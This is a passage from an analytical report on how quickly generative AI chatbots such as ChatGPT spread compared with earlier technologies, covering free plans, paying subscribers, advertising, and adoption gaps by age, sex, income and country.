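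The 1984 question probably also makes PC adoption look faster than it was. It asked about using "a computer", so some of the workers who said yes would have been using terminals connected to larger machines, which offices had well before 1981.

Outside work, adoption of generative AI reached 34% after two years, compared with 5% for the PC after three. Deming, one of the economists, suggested in Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* that generative AI spread faster because people already had the computers and internet connections it needed by 2022.

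### Older household technologies

Epoch AI made a broader comparison, starting with a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig that shows the share of US households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies over the past century or so. For each technology, Epoch AI measured the time from introduction until 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households had it. It then drew a trend line for each of these levels and extended the lines to 2022.

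Based on the long-run trend, the time for a new technology to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years for one introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000, but the time to reach the first 10% did not fall. If ChatGPT had followed the trend, it would have reached 10% of the population in about 8 years, 30% in ten and a half, and 70% in about 13.

Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week just under two years after its release. A late-2024 survey by Bick and colleagues supports this estimate, finding that 19% of working-age adults had used ChatGPT in the previous week. Working-age adults are about three-fifths of the population, so these users alone make up about 11% of all Americans.

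Epoch AI's estimate that weekly use reached 30% only about six months later is less certain. American use would have had to triple in that time, while ChatGPT's worldwide user count roughly doubled. Edison Research's survey of February 2026 found that 36% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, or about 28% of the whole population if children are counted as non-users. Weekly use may therefore have reached 30% several months later than estimated, perhaps as late as early 2026. That would still be little more than three years after release, compared with the predicted ten and a half.

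Epoch AI's chart includes only technologies that reached 70% adoption. Its data end in 2005, when the internet hadn't yet reached that level, so the chart omits the earlier technology that most resembles a chatbot.

### Choosing the starting year

Epoch AI concluded that AI had probably spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Verasight called it the steepest adoption curve on record for a major consumer technology. Such comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. CTV News, for example, reported that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, which is correct if counted from September 2006, when it opened to the general public. It took eight years from 2004, when its first users joined at Harvard. OpenAI reached a billion users three years and eight months after it released ChatGPT.

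Verasight's comparison understates how long AI took to spread. Around the end of 2025, Verasight found that 64% of adults had used AI tools in the past month, and calculated that AI had gained as many users in two years as mobile phones had in eight. ChatGPT was already three years old by then. Counting from its release, AI spread less than three times as fast as the mobile phone, rather than four times as fast.

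Choosing an earlier start date for the PC would widen AI's lead over it. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then, the 1984 figure of 20% would come seven years after the start. Choosing an earlier start date for AI would narrow its lead. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in 2020, and counting from then, generative AI took about six years to pass 60%, only a year or so less than the internet took.

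But this comparison is uneven. GPT-3's users were mostly programmers, so the equivalent starting point for the internet would be its years as a university and government network, long before 1995. Under any rule that treats the technologies alike, such as counting from the first product that ordinary people could readily use, AI still spread clearly faster. The claim should be limited to generative AI, though. If "AI" includes Siri or the software that had been ranking search results for years, it spread over a much longer period and the comparison is meaningless.

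### Free use and bought machines

Trying ChatGPT costs nothing, whereas a family that wanted a computer in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in the 1990s needed a modem and a subscription. Bick and colleagues warn that similar adoption rates for AI and the PC at work don't imply similar benefits, because the costs were so different.

Price probably explains a good deal of why AI spread faster than the PC. In 1984, employers paid for the computers their office workers used, and AI was only slightly more widespread at work than the PC had been then. At home, where people had to pay for the computer themselves, AI was almost seven times as widespread. Price can't be the whole reason, since employers had to find the money too, and a computer in 1984 had fewer obvious uses in a home than in an office.

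It may be fairer to compare ChatGPT with other free services that run on devices people already own. It reached 100 million users faster than Instagram, Spotify and almost every other product, but Epoch AI names two likely exceptions: the mobile game Pokémon Go and Threads, the social network that Meta launched for people who already had Instagram accounts. The figure for Pokémon Go is for downloads, a looser measure than users. Very few free services of this kind have gone on to reach a billion weekly users.

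AI's spread looks much less dramatic if only people who pay are counted. OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026. The figure of 100 million it reported in December also includes business plans, according to Faisal.

### People and households

Epoch AI compared the share of individuals who use ChatGPT with the share of households that owned older technologies. This understates ChatGPT's relative spread, because one telephone or television was enough to count a whole household, while each ChatGPT user counts only once. If 30% of people use ChatGPT, the share of households with at least one user would normally be higher. For two-person households, it would be 51% if each person's use were unrelated to the other's (100% minus 70% of 70%). Couples probably have similar habits, so the real figure would be between 30% and 51%.

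Measuring both on the same basis would therefore widen AI's lead over the trend. The comparison with the PC and the internet doesn't have this problem, because Bick and colleagues used data on individuals for all three technologies.

### Trying and relying

In Verasight's survey, 64% of adults had used AI tools in the past month, but that includes anyone who asked a chatbot a single question and hardly depends on AI. Half of adults said they used the tools at least weekly, and 26% said daily. Only 21% of users said AI had replaced even one task they used to do themselves.

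The older figures also include occasional users, because the government's surveys in years such as 1984 and 2001 asked whether people used a computer or the internet, not how often. Comparing them with figures for any use of AI is therefore fair. A much harsher test compares only daily users of AI with everyone who used the internet at all. On that test, AI no longer leads but roughly matches the internet. Daily use of generative AI was 26% after three years, while internet use, which rose from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh, would have been near 28% in its third.

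A household that bought a computer was also likely to keep it for years, while a person can stop using ChatGPT at any time at no cost. AI adoption could therefore fall, as PC adoption never did, but by mid-2026 it had not fallen in any quarter of the Real-Time Population Survey.

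## Why people tried it and kept using it

Most people who heard about ChatGPT could try it within minutes, for free, on a phone they already owned, which explains much of its early spread. It is harder to tell which later changes brought in more people, because companies were improving their chatbots, giving away paid plans and building AI into other software at the same time. The evidence on why people kept using chatbots is weaker still, because it comes mainly from OpenAI's own records.

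### The first try

Trying a chatbot takes a device, a connection and some idea of what to type. India had 730 million smartphones by late 2025, and mobile data there cost 9.2 cents per gigabyte, according to *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. At that price, the 21 gigabytes the average Indian used each month would cost less than $2, and text conversations need very little of that data.

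ChatGPT has had a free version from the start. On 10 August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and gave free users a newer standard model, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026). The company's weekly users rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the two months around that date. The change probably explains little of the rise, because anyone who reaches a message limit is already a weekly user, and removing the limit mostly lets existing users chat more.

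Chatbots also let people use ordinary language, provided the model handles their language well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of the total since July 2023. Better models may be one reason, but all three probably started from very small shares, and more of their speakers would have heard of ChatGPT over those years anyway.

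Which chatbot people choose depends on promotion and availability as well as price. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) says the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is popular in Africa partly because it is entirely free. Microsoft estimates that use there is two to four times as high as in other regions. But ChatGPT also has a free version, and Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek and worked with African telecom firms. DeepSeek's largest market shares outside China are in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services face restrictions, so availability probably matters more than price in those countries.

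### Built into search, phones and messaging

Built-in AI gives many people their first contact with a chatbot. Google shows AI answers in its search results and supplies Gemini with many Android phones. Meta has added its assistant to WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Apple connected ChatGPT to Siri in 2024 and was planning features that run on Gemini, according to Particle's *ChatGPT Hits 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Subscribers Top 50 Million* (2026).

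These placements make a first try more likely because people tend to use whatever is in front of them, but they don't necessarily create a habit. In India in November 2025, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened the app on a given day, compared with 14% of Gemini's, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Khaleej Times published. Early the next month, ChatGPT had 73 million daily users there and Gemini had 17 million. Dividing the daily numbers by those percentages gives about 160 million monthly users for ChatGPT and 120 million for Gemini, so Gemini had about three-quarters as many monthly users but less than a quarter as many daily users.

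Google's reach could explain this pattern if it leads people to open Gemini occasionally while they go to ChatGPT by choice. But people may simply have preferred ChatGPT, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

### Free subscriptions in India

In 2025, three companies gave away paid AI plans in India. OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest plan, free for a year to people who signed up during a limited period starting on 4 November. Google offered its plan through Jio, the country's largest mobile operator, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered its plan through Jio's rival Airtel. Khaleej Times reported that Google's offer covered 500 million Jio customers, but BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025) explained that customers needed certain unlimited 5G plans, so fewer people could claim it.

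All three offers have since closed to new users. *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*, a TechCrunch report copied on poweredbyai.app, described the end of OpenAI's and Perplexity's offers. Chouhan (2026) reported in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* that Jio's lasted until November 2026.

| Plan | Who could get it | Free period | Normal price for that period | Closed to new users |
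|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India | 12 months | $54 | By early 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | Jio customers on certain 5G plans | 18 months | ₹35,100 (about $400) | November 2026 |
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel customers | 12 months | $200 | January 2026 |

All three products already had free versions, so people didn't need these offers to try them. The offers mainly raised limits for heavy users. Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he used the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans for three hours a day and had kept reaching the limits of the ordinary free version. The offers also worked as advertising. Jio had attracted customers with months of free data and calls when it launched in 2016. Analysts said the companies could also benefit by training their models on conversations in India's many languages, though Hassan had opted out of this.

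ChatGPT's daily users in India rose 607% in a year, from about 10 million to 73 million, and Reuters connected the jump with the free plans. But ChatGPT Go had been free for only the last five weeks of that year, and the figures don't show how much of the growth came in those weeks. ChatGPT was also growing quickly worldwide.

The figure for Gemini matches the dates of its offer more closely. Its daily users in India rose 15%, or about 2 million, between the start of the Jio offer and early December. Gemini's monthly users worldwide grew by nearly 4% a month over the year from October 2025, so some of those people would probably have started using it without the offer. The offer's early effect on daily use was therefore modest for a plan open to so many people.

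Perplexity's figures are the best sign that a giveaway can bring in users. India's share of Perplexity's daily users rose from 7% to more than a third in a year. If use elsewhere stayed level, Indian use grew more than sixfold. A general improvement in the product would have raised use in every country and left India's share about the same, so the cause must have been particular to India. The Airtel offer is the obvious candidate, although interest in AI was also rising quickly in India, as ChatGPT's growth there shows.

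It is less clear whether these users will pay. India accounted for about 20% of generative AI app downloads but only about 1% of in-app spending, according to poweredbyai.app. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warned that the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026) reported that some people who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer could appear after they said the plan was too expensive and they were switching to Gemini.

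Renewals will be imperfect evidence that people value the plan, because some will forget to cancel. Perplexity began asking for a payment card partway through its free offer, and Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026) reported that users distrusted the requirement, which the original terms hadn't mentioned. The number of people still paying a few months after renewal will be better evidence.

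### South Korea's sudden rise

Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption in South Korea rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, the largest increase of any country. Microsoft attributes the increase to new government policies, models that were better at Korean, and a craze in April 2025 for using ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

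The picture craze came too early to directly explain the rise in adoption in the second half of the year. Someone who first used ChatGPT in April already counted as a user in the first half, so their continued use would keep the adoption rate up but not raise it further. The craze could have raised the second-half figure only indirectly, for instance if those users later persuaded friends to try ChatGPT.

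South Korea's government measures coincided with the rise in users, but most could hardly have produced new users so quickly. In the second half of 2025 the government reorganised its national AI committee and announced plans for more specialist science schools. Microsoft also mentions AI in schools, workplaces and public services, which could plausibly have brought in users faster, but it gives no figures for how many people started that way.

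Language is the most convincing of the three explanations. On a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point and says it was released to all users in April 2025, but OpenAI had opened it to free users, with limits, in May 2024. GPT-5's release in August 2025 fits the timing better.

Adoption in South Korea rose by 4.8 points, a little over two points more than was typical in English-speaking countries, where people already had models that worked well in their language. Over the same period, adoption rose by 2.0 points in the United States, 2.4 in Australia, 2.5 in Britain and 2.9 in both Ireland and New Zealand. South Korea's additional rise is a rough estimate of how much a local cause could explain. The models' improved Korean could account for it, but so could anything else particular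 to the country.

In the next quarter, South Korea's adoption rate rose another 6.4 percentage points to 37.1%, Digital Today reported, even though GPT-5 had already earned full marks on the Korean test. People may have taken time to notice the improvement, or the test may miss further progress, but something else may also have driven the growth. Twelve of the 15 fastest-growing markets that quarter were in Asia. Microsoft again attributed the growth partly to better Asian-language models. The regional pattern makes this more plausible but doesn't show how much language contributed.

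### Did viral pictures bring lasting growth?

OpenAI's worldwide user counts show no lasting acceleration after the Ghibli craze. ChatGPT added roughly 200 million weekly users in the four months before the end of March 2025 and another 200 million in the four months after. The March count came days after OpenAI released the image feature, so it may include the first rush of new users. Counts this far apart would also miss a short spike, and the craze could have kept growth from slowing.

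ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*, a summary of Sensor Tower data by India's institute of accountants, similarly credited some of Gemini's growth in 2025 to its image model, nicknamed Nano Banana. Users were also spending nearly 11 minutes a day in the app, up 120% since March. The timing makes the explanation plausible, but Google was improving and promoting Gemini in other ways that year. A stronger test would track how many of the people who joined to make pictures were still using Gemini months later.

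### Who pays

OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users. Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) gave the same figures as Faisal.

That total includes business subscriptions. In February, OpenAI had 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, Goodwin reported on the trade site Search Engine Land. The combined number of paying users therefore grew by about 70% between February and December.

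| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2025 | 35 million | 700 million | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, which used press reports and elsewhere rounds the April figure to about 5%. The July subscriber count is from LexisNexis' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*. The earlier counts may treat business users differently, so the small changes before 2026 mean little.

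The share of ChatGPT users who pay fell while the service was adding free users fastest, and has since doubled from its low point. OpenAI had projected that 8.5% of weekly users would pay by 2030. It has almost reached that share four years early, but with fewer than half the 2.6 billion weekly users it expected.

Cheaper plans may explain part of the increase. ChatGPT Go costs about $5 a month in India, and OpenAI has since launched it in many other countries. Dots, the company's always-on assistant, can't explain much of the increase, because OpenAI opened it to Plus subscribers only on the day it announced the 100 million total. Automatic renewals in India had begun a month earlier, so the total may include some people who hadn't noticed their free year had ended.

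### Advertising

About eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing. For the service's first three years, OpenAI covered the computing costs of free use with investors' money and income from paying customers. It introduced advertising in February 2026.

The first ads were text in a box marked "sponsored" below the conversation. In October OpenAI said it would test ads with pictures in the United States, starting with people who were generating images. People on the Plus and Pro plans don't see ads, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Gupta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that ads in India reach users of the Go plan as well as free users. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see conversations, and that ads won't appear beside topics such as health or politics.

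By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Ads ran in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

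OpenAI says advertising is a way to keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion people, but in August ads supplied only a small part of the company's consumer income, about $1 a year for each weekly user. Even at $5 a month each, the 50 million consumer subscribers it had in February would have brought in about $3 billion a year.

Advertising income also depends heavily on where users live. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's users were outside the United States and Canada in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. The image-sharing site Pinterest earned an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. If ChatGPT's ads followed the same pattern, North Americans would be about a tenth of its users but produce about four-fifths of its advertising income, so free use in poorer countries would still depend on money from richer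 ones.

### Six months after signing up

OpenAI's best evidence that people formed a habit is in its June 2026 release, which tracks users from the day they opened an account. After six months, they were sending 50% more messages a day than when they joined and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and tracked their activity until the end of May. It left out people under 18, banned users and anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after signing up. To measure depth of use, it compared each user's messages over the latest 28 days with their first 28. To measure the range of tasks, it used software to sort messages into 53 categories and counted how many each person had ever used. Only people who joined by the end of November 2025 could be tracked for six months, so the main results come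 from about six weeks of sign-ups.

The doubling in tasks is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can't fall. Someone who used AI for four kinds of task in the first month, then tried one new kind in each of the next four months, would double their count even if they had since stopped using it for all of the original four.

The 50% rise in messages that OpenAI reports is hard to interpret because the company doesn't specify whether it counted people who had quit as sending zero messages. Suppose ten people each send four messages a day in their first month. Six months later, five of them send six a day and the other five have quit. The average is up 50% among the remaining users but down 25% across all ten. The reported rise is strong evidence of deepening use only if the average includes the people who quit.

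Even a real increase in use may occur either because people find more uses for a chatbot as they gain experience or because the product improves. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT helps to separate these causes because it followed cohorts that had joined at different times. Use among the older cohorts began rising at the same time, in late 2024. If experience were the main cause, each cohort's use would have risen a certain number of months after it joined. The simultaneous rise suggests that something changed for everyone, most likely better models and new features, though wider acceptance of AI at work could have had a similar effect.

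The 2026 data aren't enough to make this distinction, because everyone who reached six months had joined at nearly the same time. OpenAI also released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, shortly before those users reached six months, and some of the new tasks they tried may not have worked as well when they signed up.

### How often people use it

Most American users of generative AI use it weekly but not daily. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, updated in November 2026, about a quarter of users report daily use. That is roughly 15% of all working-age adults, compared with about 55% who use it every week.

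These figures are compatible with OpenAI's. Someone who goes from two messages a week to three has increased their use by 50% and still doesn't use ChatGPT every day. Averages can also rise because a small group of heavy users sends many more messages, while most people's habits barely change.

App data can make daily use look more common than surveys do. Someone who opens ChatGPT every other day is counted as a user on half of all days, but would tell a survey that they don't use it daily. So the 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India who opened it on a given day probably included many people who didn't use it every day.

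## Who took it up and who did not

ChatGPT's first users were mostly men. By 2026 women had caught up in numbers, but older people, poorer Americans and poorer countries were still well behind. Some of these gaps shrink in relative terms but grow in percentage points, because use in a group that starts from a low level can grow at a faster rate and still rise by fewer points.

### Age

Among American adults, 63% of those under 50 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use has risen in every age group since 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

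| Age | Use chatbots, August 2024 | Use chatbots, February 2026 | Use them daily, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
| 30 to 49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50 to 64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

The gap in chatbot use between people under 30 and the oldest group was 43 percentage points in both 2024 and 2026, but the relative difference shrank. People under 30 were 4.6 times as likely as the oldest group to use a chatbot in 2024 and 2.9 times as likely in 2026.

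People aged 50 to 64 have now reached the level of adoption that people in their thirties and forties had reached a year and a half earlier. Those 65 and over have nearly reached the earlier level of the 50-to-64 group. So far, older Americans seem late to adopt AI more than opposed to it, although adoption among the oldest may well level off sooner than among everyone else.

Pew dropped its awareness question between the two surveys, which may explain a small part of the rise in use among older people. The question probably led Pew to miss more older users than younger ones, since even in 2026, 30% of people 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 5% of those under 30.

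Older users also open chatbots less often. About three in ten do so daily, compared with more than half of users in their thirties and forties. One likely reason is that many people over 65 have retired. But even among people with jobs, only 18% of the oldest group use chatbots for work, compared with 43% of those aged 30 to 49.

ChatGPT's records show the same trend in other countries. In the year to mid-2026, people over 35 sent a growing share of messages almost everywhere, and OpenAI found increases of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Users under 35 still sent the largest share at the start of the year, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). These figures cover only users who gave their age. They also count messages, so the share could rise because more people over 35 joined or because existing users in that age group wrote more.

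### Men and women

Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of ChatGPT's users had typically masculine names in the first few months after its release. Typically masculine and feminine names became about equally common among users in 2025, and by early 2026 feminine names were in the majority.

OpenAI doesn't collect information on users' sex, so it infers this from their names. It uses lists that classify names as typically feminine, such as Maria, or typically masculine, such as Thomas, and excludes names that are neither. It also excludes countries where it can classify fewer than half of the active users.

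Inferring users' sex from their names has several weak points. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. Many Chinese names lose the characters that hint at a person's sex when they are written in Latin letters. Some people sign up under a nickname or share an account with a spouse, and visitors who don't log in give no name. Unclassified users create the most uncertainty. If OpenAI can't classify the names of 30% of users, and 52% of the rest have feminine names, the true share of women could be anywhere from 36% to 66%, depending on how many of the unclassified users are women.

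The rise in the female share from 20% to more than half is still too large for such errors to explain. Random mistakes would pull the result towards an even split, so the early imbalance was, if anything, larger than the estimate. The small female majority is less certain, because a slight bias in the name lists could produce it.

The worldwide total also combines countries with very different gender balances. OpenAI lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the places where messages from users with feminine names most exceed those from users with masculine names. Use remains most heavily male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

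In the United States, 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots in February 2026, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years earlier, men had led by 11 points. But Gottfried and colleagues found that men were more likely than women to use a chatbot daily (27% compared with 20%) and to feel very confident about using one.

Men and women also differ in which products they use. Equal shares use ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women use Microsoft's Copilot, and men are also more likely to use Gemini, Grok and Claude. OpenAI's records describe ChatGPT, the chatbot on which American women have caught up most fully, so they may overstate how far the gap has closed for chatbots in general.

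### Income, race and place

In the same Pew survey, 41% of lower-income Americans used chatbots, as did 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income Americans. Pew classes a household of three as lower-income below about $51,900 a year and upper-income above about $155,600, after adjusting for local living costs.

Price probably explains little of this 25-point gap, because the main chatbots have free versions. The gap is smaller, at 19 points, for smart speakers, which people have to buy. Familiarity seems to matter more. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, against 4% of upper-income adults. Well-paid people are also more likely to have office jobs in which a chatbot is useful, and Pew's comparison doesn't separate the effect of income from that of work or education.

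Web browsing records from American households show that the income gap in AI use widened between 2021 and 2024. Some widening was inevitable because almost nobody used these tools in 2021, so the gap began close to zero. The records stop before 2025, when ChatGPT's worldwide user count more than doubled, so they can't show whether poorer households have since begun to catch up.

White, Black and Hispanic Americans use chatbots at nearly the same rate, between 46% and 49%. Among Asian Americans, 70% use them, and roughly half use one every day. Differences in age, sex, income and education don't account for their higher rate. Pew's figures for Asian adults represent only those who speak English.

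AI use in the United States also varies by where people live. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts average use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and describes a significant divide between them and rural ones. Microsoft partly attributes the country's ranking of only 21st in the world to this unevenness, but the effect can't be large. If every rural county matched the metropolitan average, the national rate would be about 33%, still far below the rates in Ireland or France.

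### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point from the first. The rate was 28.8% in the Global North (rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea) and 16.2% in the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. RYT9's Thai news report *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) gives the fullest account of these results.

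| Rank | Country | Share using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| 2 | Singapore | 64.3% |
| 3 | Ireland | 49.9% |
| 4 | France | 49.6% |
| 5 | Norway | 49.4% |
| 6 | Spain | 45.1% |
| 7 | New Zealand | 44.1% |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 43.7% |
| 9 | Netherlands | 43.5% |
| 10 | Qatar | 43.5% |
| 12 | South Korea | 40.6% |
| 21 | United States | 33.0% |

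Press accounts give different adoption rates for the leading country, the United Arab Emirates. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%, but that was the country's first-quarter rate, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) gives 73.3%, which matches the Thai report. The higher figure also fits Jassem's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026), which describes the country increasing its lead over second-placed Singapore.

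About two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, although people there are much less likely to use AI than people in the Global North. This estimate comes from the three averages. Together they imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South, since the world figure would not otherwise be 18.8%. Weighting each region's adoption rate by its share of the population then gives the split of users.

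Wealth explains much of the difference in rates. A Google study, reported by 邱 (2026) in *AI也有貧富差距？*, found that AI use per person closely tracks economic output per person. Wealth doesn't explain everything, since Japan's rate, 24.7%, is half that of Ireland or France. Microsoft attributes the South's lower rate to poor access to electricity and the internet and to a lack of digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions.

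All of these obstacles are plausible, but Microsoft's estimate is not independent evidence for those involving equipment. Its method lowers a country's rate when there are few computers per person, so countries with poor infrastructure would show lower use even if people with devices used AI at the same rate everywhere. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data, so the estimates for those places are less certain.

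### Are poorer countries catching up?

In August 2026 OpenAI said the adoption gap between countries was closing. In September Microsoft put the gap between the Global North and Global South at 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025.

Both statements can be true at once. Suppose use rises from 20% to 30% in a rich country and from 2% to 6% in a poor one. Use has tripled in the poor country and grown by half in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 18 percentage points to 24. If each country kept growing at its own rate, use would next reach 45% and 18%, a gap of 27 points, and then 67.5% and 54%, a gap of 13.5. A growing gap in percentage points can therefore be an early stage of catching up.

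OpenAI's June data show the proportional growth in weekly ChatGPT users since July 2023 for each group of countries. Growth was fastest in countries with a low score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. These countries had few users in 2023, so a modest number of new users produces a high growth rate.

The August claim rests instead on a ranking of countries by messages per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the second quarter, and the Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places in the first. But ranks don't show how large the gaps in use between countries are. Haiti's move from 91st to 82nd probably took it past countries with similarly low use, and could have happened while the gap between Haiti and the leaders grew. Some rich countries also rose in the first quarter, Japan by eight places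 and Austria by four.

Microsoft publishes adoption rates for both groups, which allows a more direct test.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

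Between the first and last rows, the North's rate grew by 26% and the South's by 24%. The arithmetic in the example is therefore not the full explanation, because it would have the South's rate growing faster in proportion. The South's rate did grow slightly faster in the latest quarter, by 5.2% against 4.7%, but rounding could account for the difference. 凤凰网 reports that Japan had the largest proportional rise of any economy that quarter, at about a tenth.

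In late 2025, adoption grew by about 8% in both the North and the South, relative to where each had started. Microsoft's January report exaggerated the contrast by saying that adoption in the North grew "nearly twice as fast", based on a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what each company counts. OpenAI's growth figures start in July 2023, and poorer countries may have done most of their catching up before Microsoft's data began in 2025. OpenAI also records phone use directly, whereas Microsoft infers it from web traffic and could miss growth in countries where most people go online by phone. OpenAI leaves out countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, such as China, whose population weighs heavily in any world average.

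OpenAI's data are good evidence that ChatGPT has spread quickly in poorer countries from a very low base. But they don't show that the gap with rich countries is shrinking, because that would take figures for users per person in each group over time. Microsoft's estimates are a better guide to the gap, although they are uncertain about phone use. They show that it has widened in percentage points since early 2025, and that people in the North have remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

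### People who do not use chatbots

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and most of them don't plan to start. Pew asked these non-users about five possible reasons. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of concerns about data privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason, though a majority called it at least a minor one. Fear of other people's judgment came last, at less than one in five.

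Respondents choosing from a fixed list can't raise objections that aren't on it, such as worry about jobs or dislike of the companies involved. "Lack of interest" is also hard to interpret, because it may describe someone who tried a chatbot and found no use for it or someone who has little idea what a chatbot does. The second kind is probably common among older people. People who have heard nothing about chatbots make up nearly two-fifths of non-users aged 65 and over, assuming none of them use one.

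Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, and also the most likely to use a chatbot. Pessimism about AI therefore does not seem to explain why some age groups use it less.

Roughly seven in ten non-users told Pew that they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Another 16% said they were somewhat likely to, and 5% said highly likely. The non-users who were not at all likely to start make up about a fifth of all adults, close to the 22% who told Verasight that they never use AI tools.

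Chatbot use could still grow quickly despite these answers. If only the 21% of non-users who call themselves likely to start did so, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about 11 points in a year, from 49% to 60%. That is the pace Pew's figures imply for the 18 months before the survey. Stated intentions are only a rough guide, since some people who plan to start never do, while others start unexpectedly after changing jobs or having a relative set up the app.

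People's reasons for not using AI suggest different remedies. Clearer limits on what companies do with conversations might persuade someone worried about privacy, and a short lesson might be enough for someone who doesn't know how to begin. Neither would do much for someone who has no use for a chatbot. In poorer countries, where many people face obstacles unrelated to preference, the World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools that do one task and suit local languages and needs.

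Some people who don't use chatbots may never want a separate AI product. Among Americans 65 and over, 38% read AI search summaries, so at least 15% of that age group read them without using a chatbot.

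## Voice assistants in the home

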